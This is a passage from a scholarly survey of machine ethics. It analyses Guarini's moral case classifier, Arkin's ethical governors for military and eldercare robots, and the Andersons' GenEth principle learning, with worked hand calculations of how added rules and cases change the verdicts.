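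Guarini trained the network to follow that distinction, using four cases of allowing someone to die to gain freedom from an imposed burden, all permissible, and four of killing for the same end, all impermissible. The testing set had 33 cases of each kind, and the network classified every case of allowing death as permissible and every killing as impermissible. It generalised from a few examples, but a program that checked only whether somebody killed would have given the same 66 answers. Guarini reports no overall error rate for the 267 testing cases. He was more interested in how the network represented them.

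He considered three explanations for these verdicts:

- Killing counts in favour of permissibility, and freedom from a burden counts against it.
- Killing counts against permissibility and freedom counts in favour, but killing outweighs freedom.
- Killing to gain freedom counts against permissibility as a single whole, with no separate contribution from either part.

To test the first two explanations, he gave the network incomplete cases. It classified "Jack kills Jill", which was not a training case, as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless pattern but kept the freedom from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. This rules out the first explanation and supports the second.

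The second explanation relies on contributory standards. Under a contributory standard, a feature counts for or against an action, much as a prima facie duty does, while a total standard settles the verdict whatever else is true. On the strong conception, a feature always contributes the same amount. On the weak conception, which Guarini prefers, the amount can vary, but the feature always counts in the same direction. A hand calculation shows that fixed weights of −2 for killing, +1 for freedom and 0 for allowing to die reproduce all the outputs described so far, so none of them requires the amount to vary.

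Guarini examined the hidden units to rule out the third explanation. After the network has read a case, the 24 values of these units can serve as the coordinates of a point. He drew each case as a coloured cone whose position, size, tilt and colours show the 14 directions in which the cases vary most. Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the main direction. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents pushed cases toward one end, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering pushed them toward the other. He argues that such regular effects of single features would be hard to explain if each combination were an indivisible whole.

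Guarini also found that one case of killing to escape a burden came out impermissible even though its point was closer to the permissible cases. His explanation is that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units, but the reverse is true in the connections to the output.

A simpler possible explanation for the mismatch is that the permissible cases are more scattered, which could produce it without any change in how the network weighs killing and freedom. Guarini measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely a group is scattered. Suppose, in an invented one-dimensional example, that the permissible cases centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible cases centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 7 is 1.75 standard deviations from the centre of the first group and 3 from the centre of the second, so it is closer to the permissible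 cases. If the output unit calls everything above 6 impermissible, the case still gets that label. Guarini says he would accept a different measure if it proved better, and that his argument for contributory standards does not depend on this one.

### Contrast cases and changed labels

In the mid-2000s, Guarini also considered how someone might use contrast cases to test and revise the classifier's labels. Contrast cases are two cases that differ in one feature and receive different verdicts. If that feature can't justify the difference, one of the verdicts has to change.

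Thomson's comparison can work this way. Someone who accepts it but labels the two cases differently because one involves killing has to decide whether the difference between killing and allowing to die is enough to justify the different labels. If it isn't, they could accept abortion after rape or conclude that disconnecting the violinist is also wrong, and the contrast alone doesn't determine which.

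Guarini suggests that someone who labels a case impermissible, although it is more similar to the permissible ones, might reason from those cases and change its label. In his network, this would favour relabelling the killing case as permissible. He presents this as one way people might reason and takes no position on abortion.

His 2013 paper does not report what happens when the network is retrained with changed labels, but we can roughly work out one possible result by hand, using fixed weights. Suppose a researcher relabels all four training cases of killing to escape a burden as permissible. Weights of −1 for killing and +2 for freedom would fit the new labels. "Jack kills Jill" would still be impermissible, but the verdict would reverse in the 33 related testing cases if nothing else in them outweighed the freedom. If the researcher relabelled only one of the four, the network would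 have to distinguish that case by some other phrase, and the effect on the 33 testing cases would depend on which phrase.

Retraining a real network to change its verdicts on one group of cases can also change its verdicts on others, because all cases share the same connections. And 59 cases are too few to determine 792 connection strengths, so two networks trained on identical labels from different starting strengths may disagree about new cases. To show that relabelling caused a reversal, a researcher would need to train several networks with the old labels and several with the new ones. In MedEthEx, by contrast, a reader can trace each bound to the cases that required it.

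### Whether moral learning needs principles

Contrast cases also matter to a philosophical dispute. Generalists think that morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains. Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, believes that moral questions have right answers but that nobody needs principles to find them. When critics asked how people could then learn right from wrong, he suggested that neural networks might show how.

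At first sight, the Moral Case Classifier supports Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that moral reasoning can do without principles. It follows mathematical rules for training and for passing signals, but nobody gave it a moral rule. Guarini replies that contributory standards are implicit in its connections, and that revising a verdict seems to require making such standards explicit. To use a contrast case, the reasoner has to pick out the feature that differs and ask what it contributes. The classifier only labels cases and does not reflect on them, so another system or a person would have to do this.

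Guarini also argues that learning would be impossible if features had no general tendencies. If killing counted neither for nor against an action until it appeared in a particular combination, a learner could not use the verdict on one combination to predict the next and would have to memorise every case separately.

Dancy takes the more moderate view that a feature can count for or against an action by default, but that the context can cancel or reverse this. Guarini tests this view with three versions of a story in which a large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave. In the first, the people inside can save themselves only by killing him. In the second, they can escape by wounding him gravely, and in the third they just have to ask him to make an effort. Even someone who thinks all three actions are permissible will probably find the first more like the second than the third. Guarini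 argues that this difference would be hard to explain if saving everyone had cancelled the moral weight of killing.

This is a strong argument against the claim that killing stops counting in the cave. It does not show that every feature always counts in the same direction, and Guarini does not claim that it does. He allows for enabling conditions, without which a feature would not count at all. For example, breaking a promise may not count against someone who could not have kept it. Other features can strengthen or weaken a feature's contribution. Planning a killing makes it worse in a bank robbery, but careful planning in a just war may make the killing less bad by keeping it under control.

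Dancy objects that we cannot learn what a feature contributes by considering it in isolation, because its contribution may depend on enabling conditions. Guarini answers that we can remove the other contributing features but keep the enabling conditions. He concedes that this works only if no contributing feature is also an enabling condition for another.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether people can state the conditions. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, acknowledges that the Andersons' learning program produced what he calls a surveyable principle, one short and simple enough for a person to reason with, but only for a very limited part of medical ethics. He adds that a computer might use principles far too long for a person. He thinks the truth would lie between particularism and generalism if features had strong general tendencies but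 nobody could list all the exceptions. He does not claim to have shown this.

The classifier is weaker evidence against Dancy than the cave argument is. Training on subcases can show the network how a verdict changes as phrases are added, and this may itself lead the network to treat features as separate contributions. Comparing it with a network trained only on complete cases would help show whether this happens, provided that the second network could learn the task.

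Jackson (2016) defends particularism in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*. He argues that particularists can learn from imaginary cases, even though they cannot assume that a feature that matters in one case matters in the same way elsewhere. He bases his account on John Dewey's analysis of imagination. If he is right, a contrast case could lead someone to change a verdict without giving them a standard to apply to the next case.

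### Adding a concept

A new concept is harder to add than a new case. Guarini imagines two cases: Jack rapes Jill, and Huey enslaves Dewey. A network given only these descriptions has no shared feature by which to connect them. A person who learns the concept of autonomy can see that both acts violate it.

The network could receive "violates autonomy" as a new pattern on its existing input units, but its response would mean little until it was trained on cases containing that phrase. One solution is to rewrite all the relevant training cases and retrain the network on the whole set. Guarini doubts that this resembles human learning, because a new concept can suddenly change how people see things.

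Guarini's alternative is to train the existing network further on a handful of cases that mention autonomy. A separate system would then detect violations of autonomy in other cases, including old ones, and add them to the descriptions. He stresses that he is unsure such training could be quick. The network might also lose some of what it learned earlier, as neural networks often do when they train only on new material. A researcher who added autonomy this way would therefore have to run all 326 original cases again to see which verdicts had changed. The same risk of forgetting applies to language models trained on moral judgments.

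## Ethical governors for military and care robots, 2007–2017

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a system that applies rules from the laws of war, written in logic, in a fixed order. Unlike with Guarini's network, a designer can largely work out in advance which verdicts an addition will change.

Communications of the ACM reports that Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 for three years of work on a survey of opinion on lethal robots, a design and a prototype. His publisher, Routledge, quotes his hypothesis that intelligent robots can behave more ethically on the battlefield than humans currently can. But Schneier, in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes Arkin's 2007 report, which describes these first steps in the design as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

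### How the governor checks an attack

Arkin's ethical governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. He took the name from the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor checks only lethal actions. If it blocks one, the robot returns to its mission. The governor also reports the reason so the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative.

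The first part of the governor turns data from sensors, maps and mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". The second part compares these statements with a stored set of constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition on lethal force or an obligation to use it. Its record gives its legal source, a description in plain language, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical form that the program can evaluate. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property has this logical form:

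*TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark*

"Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. The rules of engagement for each mission go into short-term memory, so commanders can replace them for the next one.

### What one more rule does

The governor considers an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military necessity exists and somebody has assumed responsibility. It then permits the attack if and only if all of these conditions hold:

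- The robot has identified the target with enough certainty (*D*).
- Every active prohibition *F* is false in the situation.
- At least one active obligation *O* is true.
- Some weapon and release position violates no prohibition and keeps the estimated collateral harm within a limit (*H*).

For *m* prohibitions and *n* obligations, the rule is:

permit = *D* ∧ ¬*F*₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬*F*ₘ ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ *H*

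A reader can work out the effect of an added rule by hand from this formula. Adding a prohibition gives every attack another condition to meet, so it can change the verdict from "attack" to "hold fire" but never the reverse. Adding an obligation gives the governor another possible reason to attack, so it can only change "hold fire" to "attack", and it cannot override a prohibition. The governor never permits an attack unless an obligation is active, so in practice an obligation works as permission to fire.

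Designers can add constraints in any order and do not need to rank them individually, because any prohibition defeats every obligation. The robot also always has an acceptable action, unlike under the two absolute bans in the earlier table, because no prohibition applies to holding fire. For the same reason, the formula cannot treat holding fire as the greater wrong. If a robot could save a group of civilians only by firing at an enemy beside a monument, the prohibition protecting the monument would still stop it from firing.

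### The estimate of collateral harm

An attack that satisfies the prohibitions and obligations must also meet the fourth condition. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It rules out any release position that would violate a prohibition, then picks the remaining position with the least estimated harm to people and buildings. If that harm is too great for the importance of the target, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon qualifies, it blocks the attack.

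Arkin's team rated military necessity from 1 to 5. Under its hypothetical limits, the prototype allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Raising a target's rating from 3 to 4 doesn't change the damage allowed, but raising it from 4 to 5 removes the limit and leaves only the prohibitions to protect civilians. A commander can therefore change the verdict from "hold fire" to "attack" by raising the rating, without adding or removing any constraints.

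Working through this search by hand shows that a new prohibition can increase or reduce the estimated harm. Suppose a bomb has two possible release positions, with estimated harms of 3 and 4, and the first would damage a monument. Without a rule about monuments, the governor selects the first position. If the rule is added and 4 is within the limit, it selects the second, which protects the monument but does more harm overall. If 4 is over the limit, the governor tries the next weapon, which may do less harm than either position.

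The search also stops at the first acceptable weapon, so it does not find the least harmful way to destroy the target. In the team's invented figures, a GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and endangers civilians within 20 feet. If the bomb is acceptable, the governor never evaluates the missile.

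### A funeral and a convoy

The team demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. An unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs searched for enemy forces in two kill zones, where military necessity was set at 2. The team had the aircraft propose an attack on every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to block.

They listed three of the active prohibitions, which cover cultural property, hospitals and targets outside the mission area. They also named one active obligation, to engage enemy convoys. More constraints were active, but the team described only those relevant to the two scenarios.

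In the first scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers are inside a kill zone, but the governor treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark. It blocks the attack because the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies.

In the second, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The obligation applies to the convoy and no prohibition does, so the governor searches for a position from which to release the bomb. It rejects a position that would damage the hospital because a prohibition forbids that, and positions that would damage the apartment building because they would exceed the limit on collateral harm. It then permits the attack from a position that spares both buildings. The people in the taxi may die, but the governor treats their possible deaths as acceptable at this level of necessity.

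These were demonstrations, and the team did not vary the constraints systematically, for example by running the same scenario with one of them switched off. The table shows what such runs would produce, worked out by hand assuming that only the four listed constraints are active.

| Change to the constraints | Soldiers at the funeral | Convoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hold fire | Attack with the bomb |
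| Switch off the cultural-property prohibition | Hold fire | Attack with the bomb |
| Add an obligation to engage groups of soldiers | Hold fire | Attack with the bomb |
| Make both of these changes | Decided by the harm estimate | Attack with the bomb |
| Switch off the convoy obligation | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Add a prohibition on endangering any civilian | Hold fire | Use a missile or hold fire |

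With only these four constraints, the cemetery makes no difference to the first verdict, because no obligation covers soldiers on foot. The full set may well have included such an obligation. Running the program with and without the cultural-property prohibition would have shown whether that prohibition protected the mourners.

### A robot between patient and caregiver

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner argue that robots also need to meet moral standards outside war, for example in eldercare. Shim and Arkin adapted the governor for people with early Parkinson's disease in their 2015 paper *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. The disease can weaken facial muscles until patients look blank whatever they feel. Caregivers may then misread them, which harms the relationship. Shim and Arkin wanted a robot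 that would step in when the patient's or caregiver's dignity was at risk.

The military governor monitors a robot, while the care governor monitors two people and intervenes only when one of its rules is broken. A yes-or-no check can't tell the robot what to say or do, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules drawn from clinical manuals. They call the first four rules in the table prohibitions and the last two obligations, but breaking either kind triggers an intervention.

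| Rule | What triggers it | What the robot may say |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | The patient speaks well above his own average volume for a set time | "Let's calm down now." |
| Foul language | The patient uses more than a set number of foul words | The same |
| Interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, except for remarks like "uh-huh" | The same |
| Withdrawal | The patient is silent for longer than a set time | A question about whether he feels bad |
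| Staying | The patient's seat is empty for longer than a set time | A request to come back |
| Safety | The situation matches a risk recorded for this patient | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

The robot also turns its head to the patient or makes a suitable gesture. If several rules apply, the program ranks them in an order set by experts and picks at random between rules of equal rank. The robot can combine gestures from several rules but speaks only one sentence, taken from the highest-priority rule.

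Adding a rule therefore has a different effect here than in the military governor. When the rules are worked through by hand, a seventh rule cannot stop any of the first six from applying, but it can determine the one sentence the robot says. If a patient shouts as he leaves his seat, and the yelling rule ranks above the staying rule, the robot tells him to calm down and does not ask him to come back. If the two rules have equal rank, the robot may say either sentence, so the same behaviour can get different responses on different days.

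The robot's response also depends on what it has already tried. If an intervention fails and the same violation continues, the program is supposed to drop that intervention. But the safety rule gives the robot only one sentence to say, so if the caregiver ignores it and the program drops it, the robot can only gesture about the danger.

An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules and asked that safety take priority over everything else, that the robot not blame patients, and that the rules take more account of a patient's medical history. Shim and Arkin revised the rules accordingly. This is the only reported change to either project's rules in response to criticism, but Shim and Arkin published only the revised version and did not compare its behaviour with the original's.

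### What older viewers thought of it

Shim and Arkin planned to show videos of the robot to groups of patients and caregivers. By 2017, they and Michael Pettinati had installed the governor on a humanoid robot. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report in *Machine Ethics* that the robot could detect how loudly the patient spoke, when he stood up to leave, and when the health adviser asked him to take some medicine. The team tested four scenarios, covering yelling, withdrawal, staying and safety. In the safety scenario, the robot might warn the adviser that the patient had reacted badly to the medicine before. Foul language and interruptions had no scenarios of their own.

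In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim describes how the team recorded simulated interventions, showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and asked them in interviews whether the robot had responded appropriately. The interviews gave the team feedback for improving the rules and the robot's behaviour for further trials. But the viewers saw only one set of rules, and they judged simulated scenes as onlookers, so their answers do not show whether a real patient would feel more respected with the robot in the room.

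### Perception and the wording of rules

The main argument for explicit constraints is that they are easy to inspect. When the governor blocks an attack, it can report the constraint involved, along with its legal source and a plain-language description. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, agree that both governors can justify their decisions this way. They consider this especially important in ethics, because people who accept an unexplained route from a satnav may not accept an unexplained violation of their privacy.

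Their criticism is about the facts the governors act on. The scenario supplied the information the simulated aircraft needed, so the aircraft did not have to recognize a cemetery from a camera image. Most of the ethical systems that Dennis and Fisher reviewed either gathered evidence in very simple ways or were given the facts. Winfield and colleagues add that Arkin's governor was not tested on real robots, and that perceiving risk and context accurately is difficult even in a controlled environment.

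Arkin conceded from the start that accurate identification of targets was a major assumption. He believed it would eventually be possible despite the confusion of war, and he meant the governor to act on that information once other systems could provide it. In the meantime, the perceptual system would assign each potential target a degree of certainty, and the governor would forbid firing on any target below the mission's threshold. The robot could then manoeuvre for a better view.

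The governor holds fire when it lacks evidence for an obligation. This works well for a doubtful target but does not protect a cemetery that the robot has overlooked. The second condition of the permission rule requires every prohibition to be false, and the governor treats a prohibition as false if nothing in the evidence makes it true. If the robot is certain about the soldiers but has no record of the graves, the governor allows the attack. A new prohibition therefore protects nothing until the robot can also recognise what the prohibition covers.

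Arkin also said in a 2017 interview with Robohub that the logic does not have to be deep, because it is so explicit in many cases. The two scenarios suggest that much of the difficulty lies in translating a law into logical form before applying the logic. The law forbids attacking cultural property, but the constraint forbids attacking any target near it, which is why the soldiers in the cemetery are safe. The convoy was close to a hospital, but the hospital prohibition ruled out only release positions that would damage the building. If the team had written it like the cemetery rule, the governor would have blocked the attack before evaluating any weapons.

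Perception also influenced which rules the care robot was given. Shim and Arkin chose the six rules partly because a robot could detect violations of them systematically, and they put off subtler signals, such as slight nuances in a sentence, until the technology improves. Even a simple signal like volume can be misread. The program learns a patient's normal volume in the first few minutes of a session, so a patient who arrives shouting raises the threshold for yelling.

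The most noticeable gap in the six rules is that only the safety rule can respond to anything the caregiver does, and better sensors would not fix it. A caregiver who shouts at the patient or keeps interrupting him breaks none of the other rules, although the robot is meant to protect the dignity of both. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020), in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, suggest that a robot could step in when others misunderstand, rush or blame a person with a health condition. The six-rule design already includes microphones for both people, so a rule against shouting at the patient would need no new equipment.

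## GenEth: how a principle and its list of duties changed with each case, 2013–2019

GenEth, a general-purpose successor to MedEthEx, works out its rules from cases an ethicist gives it, whereas Arkin, Shim and their colleagues wrote the rules for their governors themselves. GenEth also builds up the list of duties and the scale for each duty, which the MedEthEx team had fixed before training began. Anderson and Anderson (2014) present it as a tool for any field in which ethicists agree about particular cases. They think machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

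### From a case to a principle

GenEth starts with no duties. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, then enters a case by stating which action is right and which ethically relevant features, such as harm, each action has. Each feature leads to a duty to minimise or maximise it, and GenEth proposes one of the two for the ethicist to confirm. For example, if the right action has the feature, GenEth proposes a duty to maximise that feature.

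As in MedEthEx, an action becomes a list of scores, and a case becomes a list of duty differentials. A principle has this form:

*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) = (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁₁ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙₘ)

Each Δ*d* is a duty differential, each *v* is a lower bound, and each bracket is a clause. Action *a*₁ is preferable to *a*₂ if the differentials meet every bound in at least one clause.

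Whenever the ethicist adds a case, GenEth relearns the principle from the whole set, much as MedEthEx did. It starts with a single clause that covers every case, positive and negative, and raises the clause's bounds until it covers no negative case. If this leaves some positive case uncovered, GenEth adds another clause with the lowest possible bounds and raises those in the same way.

*GENETH*, a 2013 paper by Anderson and Anderson, shows how a principle can be changed to exclude a negative case, using one duty scored from −1 to +1. If the right action satisfies the duty and the other action violates it, the differential between their scores is 2. In the negative case, the differential is −2. The principle's first clause requires a differential of at least −2, so it covers both cases. Raising that minimum to −1 excludes the negative case.

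The new bound also covers a differential of 0, so when two actions are equal, each is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson point this out and solve it by treating equal actions as negative cases too, which raises the bound to 1. But the larger principles they printed still contain clauses whose bounds are all −1 or lower, and these clauses also make each of two equal actions preferable to the other.

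### Contradictions that add a duty

No rule can return opposite verdicts on identical differentials, as the example of the infectious patient showed. GenEth checks each new case for such a contradiction. If it finds one, the ethicist can change a verdict, name a feature that distinguishes the two cases, or widen the scale of an existing feature.

The 2013 paper applies this procedure to medication reminders to test whether GenEth can arrive at MedEthEx's three duties without starting from them. When a patient refuses a medicine, the robot can either notify an overseer or not.

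The first patient will come to harm without the medicine, so the robot should notify the overseer. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm.

The medicine would make the second patient only a little more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify anyone. Because not notifying forgoes that benefit, GenEth suggests a duty to minimise benefit, which the ethicist rejects. But if the duty is to maximise benefit, the right action is worse on the only duty involved. GenEth accepts a case only if the right action is better on at least one duty, so a wider scale for benefit would not help. The program prompts the ethicist for another feature, and the ethicist names respect for autonomy.

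For the third patient, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, so the robot should notify. On the existing scales, this patient has the same differentials as the second one. The ethicist widens the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2, which gives the third patient a benefit differential of 4 instead of 2.

The fourth patient would get a small benefit, like the second, but does not respond to the reminder at all. Here the robot should notify, which again contradicts the second case. The ethicist adds interaction as a feature, and GenEth infers a duty to maximise it. In the final principle, an action is preferable if it meets any of these conditions:

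- Its differential on minimising harm is at least 1.
- Its differential on interaction is at least 1.
- Its differential on benefit is at least 3.
- Its differentials are at least −1 on harm, −3 on benefit, −1 on autonomy and −1 on interaction.

By a hand calculation, each addition corrected an error in the previous version of the principle. The version learned from the first patient made each action preferable to the other for the second patient. The next version would have left the third patient's overseer uninformed, and the version after that would have done the same for the fourth.

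GenEth detects that a distinction is missing, but a person has to supply it. For the silent patient, an ethicist could have decided that someone who expresses no wish has less autonomy at stake. A finer scale for autonomy would then have resolved the contradiction and left the principle with three duties instead of four. Anderson and Anderson knew which three duties they hoped to recover. Their result shows that the procedure can reach those duties, but not that other ethicists would produce the same list.

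The principle also has no clause like MedEthEx's first, which protects fully autonomous refusals. The scale for autonomy runs only from −1 to +1, so it cannot separate a fully autonomous refusal from a partly autonomous one, and any avoidable harm is enough reason to notify the overseer. Anderson and Anderson say that this dilemma did not need the wider scale. The principle they described for Nao in 2010 also lacks such a clause.

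Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* lists interaction among the features but prints a principle without the interaction clause. If that version were applied by hand, no one would be notified about the silent patient.

### Six cases for a car

The 2014 paper's main example is a car that can take control from its driver, who may be speeding, not staying in lane, or about to hit an object. The five duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to people.

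The table lists the six training cases in the order Anderson and Anderson present them. The differentials are for the right action and follow the order of the duties above. The last column, calculated by hand, shows which action the most recent printed principle would have favoured before GenEth learned from the case.

| Case | Right action | Differentials | Earlier principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lane: the driver changes lane to avoid an object | Leave control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | None yet |
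| Drifting: the driver goes in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) | Leave control |
| Hospital: the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) | Leave control |
| Hay bale: the driver brakes for a bale, but a vehicle close behind would hit the car | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) | Leave control |
| Speeding: the driver is far over the limit with no excuse | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) | Leave control |
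| Pedestrian: the driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) | Leave control |

The clear-lane case produces a principle with a single lower bound, −1 on autonomy. Taking control always lowers autonomy by 2, so under this principle the car would never take control.

GenEth corrects this when given the drifting case. It adds a bound of −1 on staying in lane to the existing clause, which we can call the driver clause because it leaves the driver in control. It also adds a lane clause, which makes an action preferable if it is at least 1 better on staying in lane.

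The principle already gives the right answer for the hospital case, although it has no bounds on speed or harm. The case adds both duties to the list but leaves the principle's clauses unchanged. The earlier calculation about justice in MedEthEx similarly showed that adding a duty does not by itself change a verdict.

The hay-bale case adds a collision clause, which requires a differential of at least 1 on preventing collisions. It also gives the driver clause a bound of −3 on harm, so the driver keeps control unless leaving them in control would be at least 4 points worse for people's safety.

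That bound is too loose to protect the pedestrian. Leaving the driver in control is only 2 worse on preventing harm, so the driver clause still applies. The collision clause doesn't apply, because Anderson and Anderson use it for damage to vehicles and score this case 0 on collisions. A principle that is complete and consistent with four training cases would therefore let the driver hit a person. It would also leave the driver who is speeding without an excuse in control.

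Anderson and Anderson do not print a five-case principle. The principle from all six cases has five clauses:

| Clause | Differentials required |
|---|---|
| Lane | Staying in lane at least 1 |
| Collision | Preventing collisions at least 1 |
| Harm | Preventing harm at least 1 |
| Speeding | Speed limit at least 1 and preventing harm at least −1 |
| Driver | Lane, autonomy, speed limit and preventing harm all at least −1 |

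The hospital case changed nothing when GenEth first learned from it, but the speeding clause now needs a bound on harm because of it. Without that bound, the speeding clause would favour taking control from the driver on the way to hospital. The harm clause would favour leaving the driver in control, so the principle would support both actions. A training case can therefore have no effect until a later case produces a clause that conflicts with it.

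The final bounds also determine the verdict in cases that nobody entered. If a driver is slightly over the speed limit, leaving the driver in control might score 2 points lower on speed than having the car take control. The driver clause allows a loss of only 1, so the car takes control. A bound of −3 would have fitted the six training cases equally well, but the principle would then have favoured both actions in this case.

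Of the five cases added after the first, the principle in place at the time got only the hospital case right. Anderson and Anderson chose the cases to introduce new considerations, so this result doesn't measure how often the principle would err in ordinary driving. They acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything a driving system might do, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

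### Actions that are each preferable to the other

According to Anderson and Anderson, a principle can define a transitive relation over a set of actions, meaning that if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*. The relation sorts the actions into ranked groups of equally preferable actions, and a machine can then choose from the top group.

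The driving principle does not always work this way. Suppose a car can avoid a collision only by leaving its lane. Leaving scores 1 higher on preventing collisions and 2 lower on staying in lane, so the differentials are (1, −2, 0, 0, 0), and the collision clause makes leaving preferable. Swapping the actions gives (−1, 2, 0, 0, 0), and the lane clause makes staying preferable, so each action is preferable to the other. The clear-lane case involves the same manoeuvre but doesn't settle the conflict, because it compares only who should be driving, and both of its actions score +1 on preventing collisions and −1 on staying in lane.

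The problem also arises when the only question is whether to take control. For example, a driver may be about to reverse into a wall when nobody is in danger. Taking control scores +1 on preventing the collision and −1 on autonomy, and leaving the driver in control scores the reverse. The differentials for taking control are (2, 0, −2, 0, 0), so the collision clause favours taking control. The driver clause favours leaving the driver in control because it has no bound on collisions. GenEth could have added such a bound to exclude the negative of the hay-bale case, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), but it used a bound on harm instead.

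One more case would fix the first problem and might fix the second. Suppose ethicists decide that the car should leave its lane to avoid the collision. GenEth would then have to add a collision bound of 0 to the lane clause to exclude the negative case. The driver clause also covers the negative case, and GenEth could exclude it there by adding the same collision bound or by raising the autonomy bound to 1. By hand calculation, both versions keep all six original verdicts. When the car is about to hit the wall, the version with the collision bound would favour only taking control. The version with the autonomy bound would still favour both actions, so the ethicists would have to enter the wall as a separate case.

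Describing a principle as an ordering leaves room for ties, in which each of two actions is preferable to the other. But these ties are not transitive, so tied actions cannot always be put in the same group. Take three actions that differ only on staying in lane, with scores of +1, 0 and −1. The driver clause allows a loss of 1, so the action scoring 0 ties with each of the others. The three still cannot form one group, because the action scoring +1 is preferable to the one scoring −1 and no clause favours the reverse.

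*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) reprints the driving principle unchanged and again describes the relation as transitive. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) addresses the conflict by stating that if one clause favours the first action and another favours the second, neither is ethically preferable and there is "no ethical justification to choose one over the other".

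This definition works fairly well for the driving principle. A preference is one-way if some clause favours one action over another and no clause favours the reverse. A hand calculation shows that one-way preferences under this principle cannot form a circle. The preferred action must be at least as good on lane, collisions and harm. In a circle, gains and losses cancel out, so all the actions would have to be equal on these three duties. They would then have to be equal on speed too, and each step would require a gain of at least 2 on autonomy, which is impossible in a circle.

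However, the 2018 definition turns some clear choices into ties. If two actions are identical except that one leads to a collision, the collision clause favours the safe one but the driver clause favours the other, so neither is preferable and a car could choose either. The same would happen in MedEthEx's contradictory cases, including those where one action is worse on every duty.

### A robot that sorts six actions

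While Arkin's governor checks an action that other software proposes, the Andersons wanted a robot to use its principle to choose the best action available. In an imagined scenario in their papers, a robot called EthEl moves between charging its batteries, visiting residents and reminding them about medicine. When a resident who is busy talking postpones a medicine that would only make him more comfortable, EthEl accepts. Later he risks being in pain without it and ignores a second reminder, so the scores change and EthEl, still using the same principle, informs a nurse.

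Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied this approach to a simulated robot and a real one in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*. As Liao and colleagues explain, the robot first reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medicine. A decision tree, built from examples provided by the project's ethicist, then scores six actions on seven duties. Finally, a sorting routine uses the learned principle to compare the actions and puts the most preferable first.

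The robot can charge itself, remind the patient, engage a patient who has been immobile, warn that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to where it waits for tasks. The project's ethicist used GenEth to develop the seven duties. The principle has ten clauses.

Liao and colleagues give an example in which the robot is fully charged and the patient has refused medicine after a reminder. The table ranks the actions from most to least preferable. It omits two duties, minimising non-interaction and preventing immobility, on which every action scores 0.

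| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Minimising harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for tasks | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning beats notifying only because it scores 1 higher on autonomy. Both beat the other actions because they do better on harm, and the clause that applies allows any loss on autonomy. Checking all the pairs by hand confirms this order, and no two actions are each preferred to the other.

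The principle also gives the expected answer in another published situation. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 set of slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, shows a table of scores for which the robot should remind the patient. Applied by hand, the ten clauses make reminding preferable to each of the other five actions because it scores 2 points better on honouring commitments.

### Explaining the robot's choice

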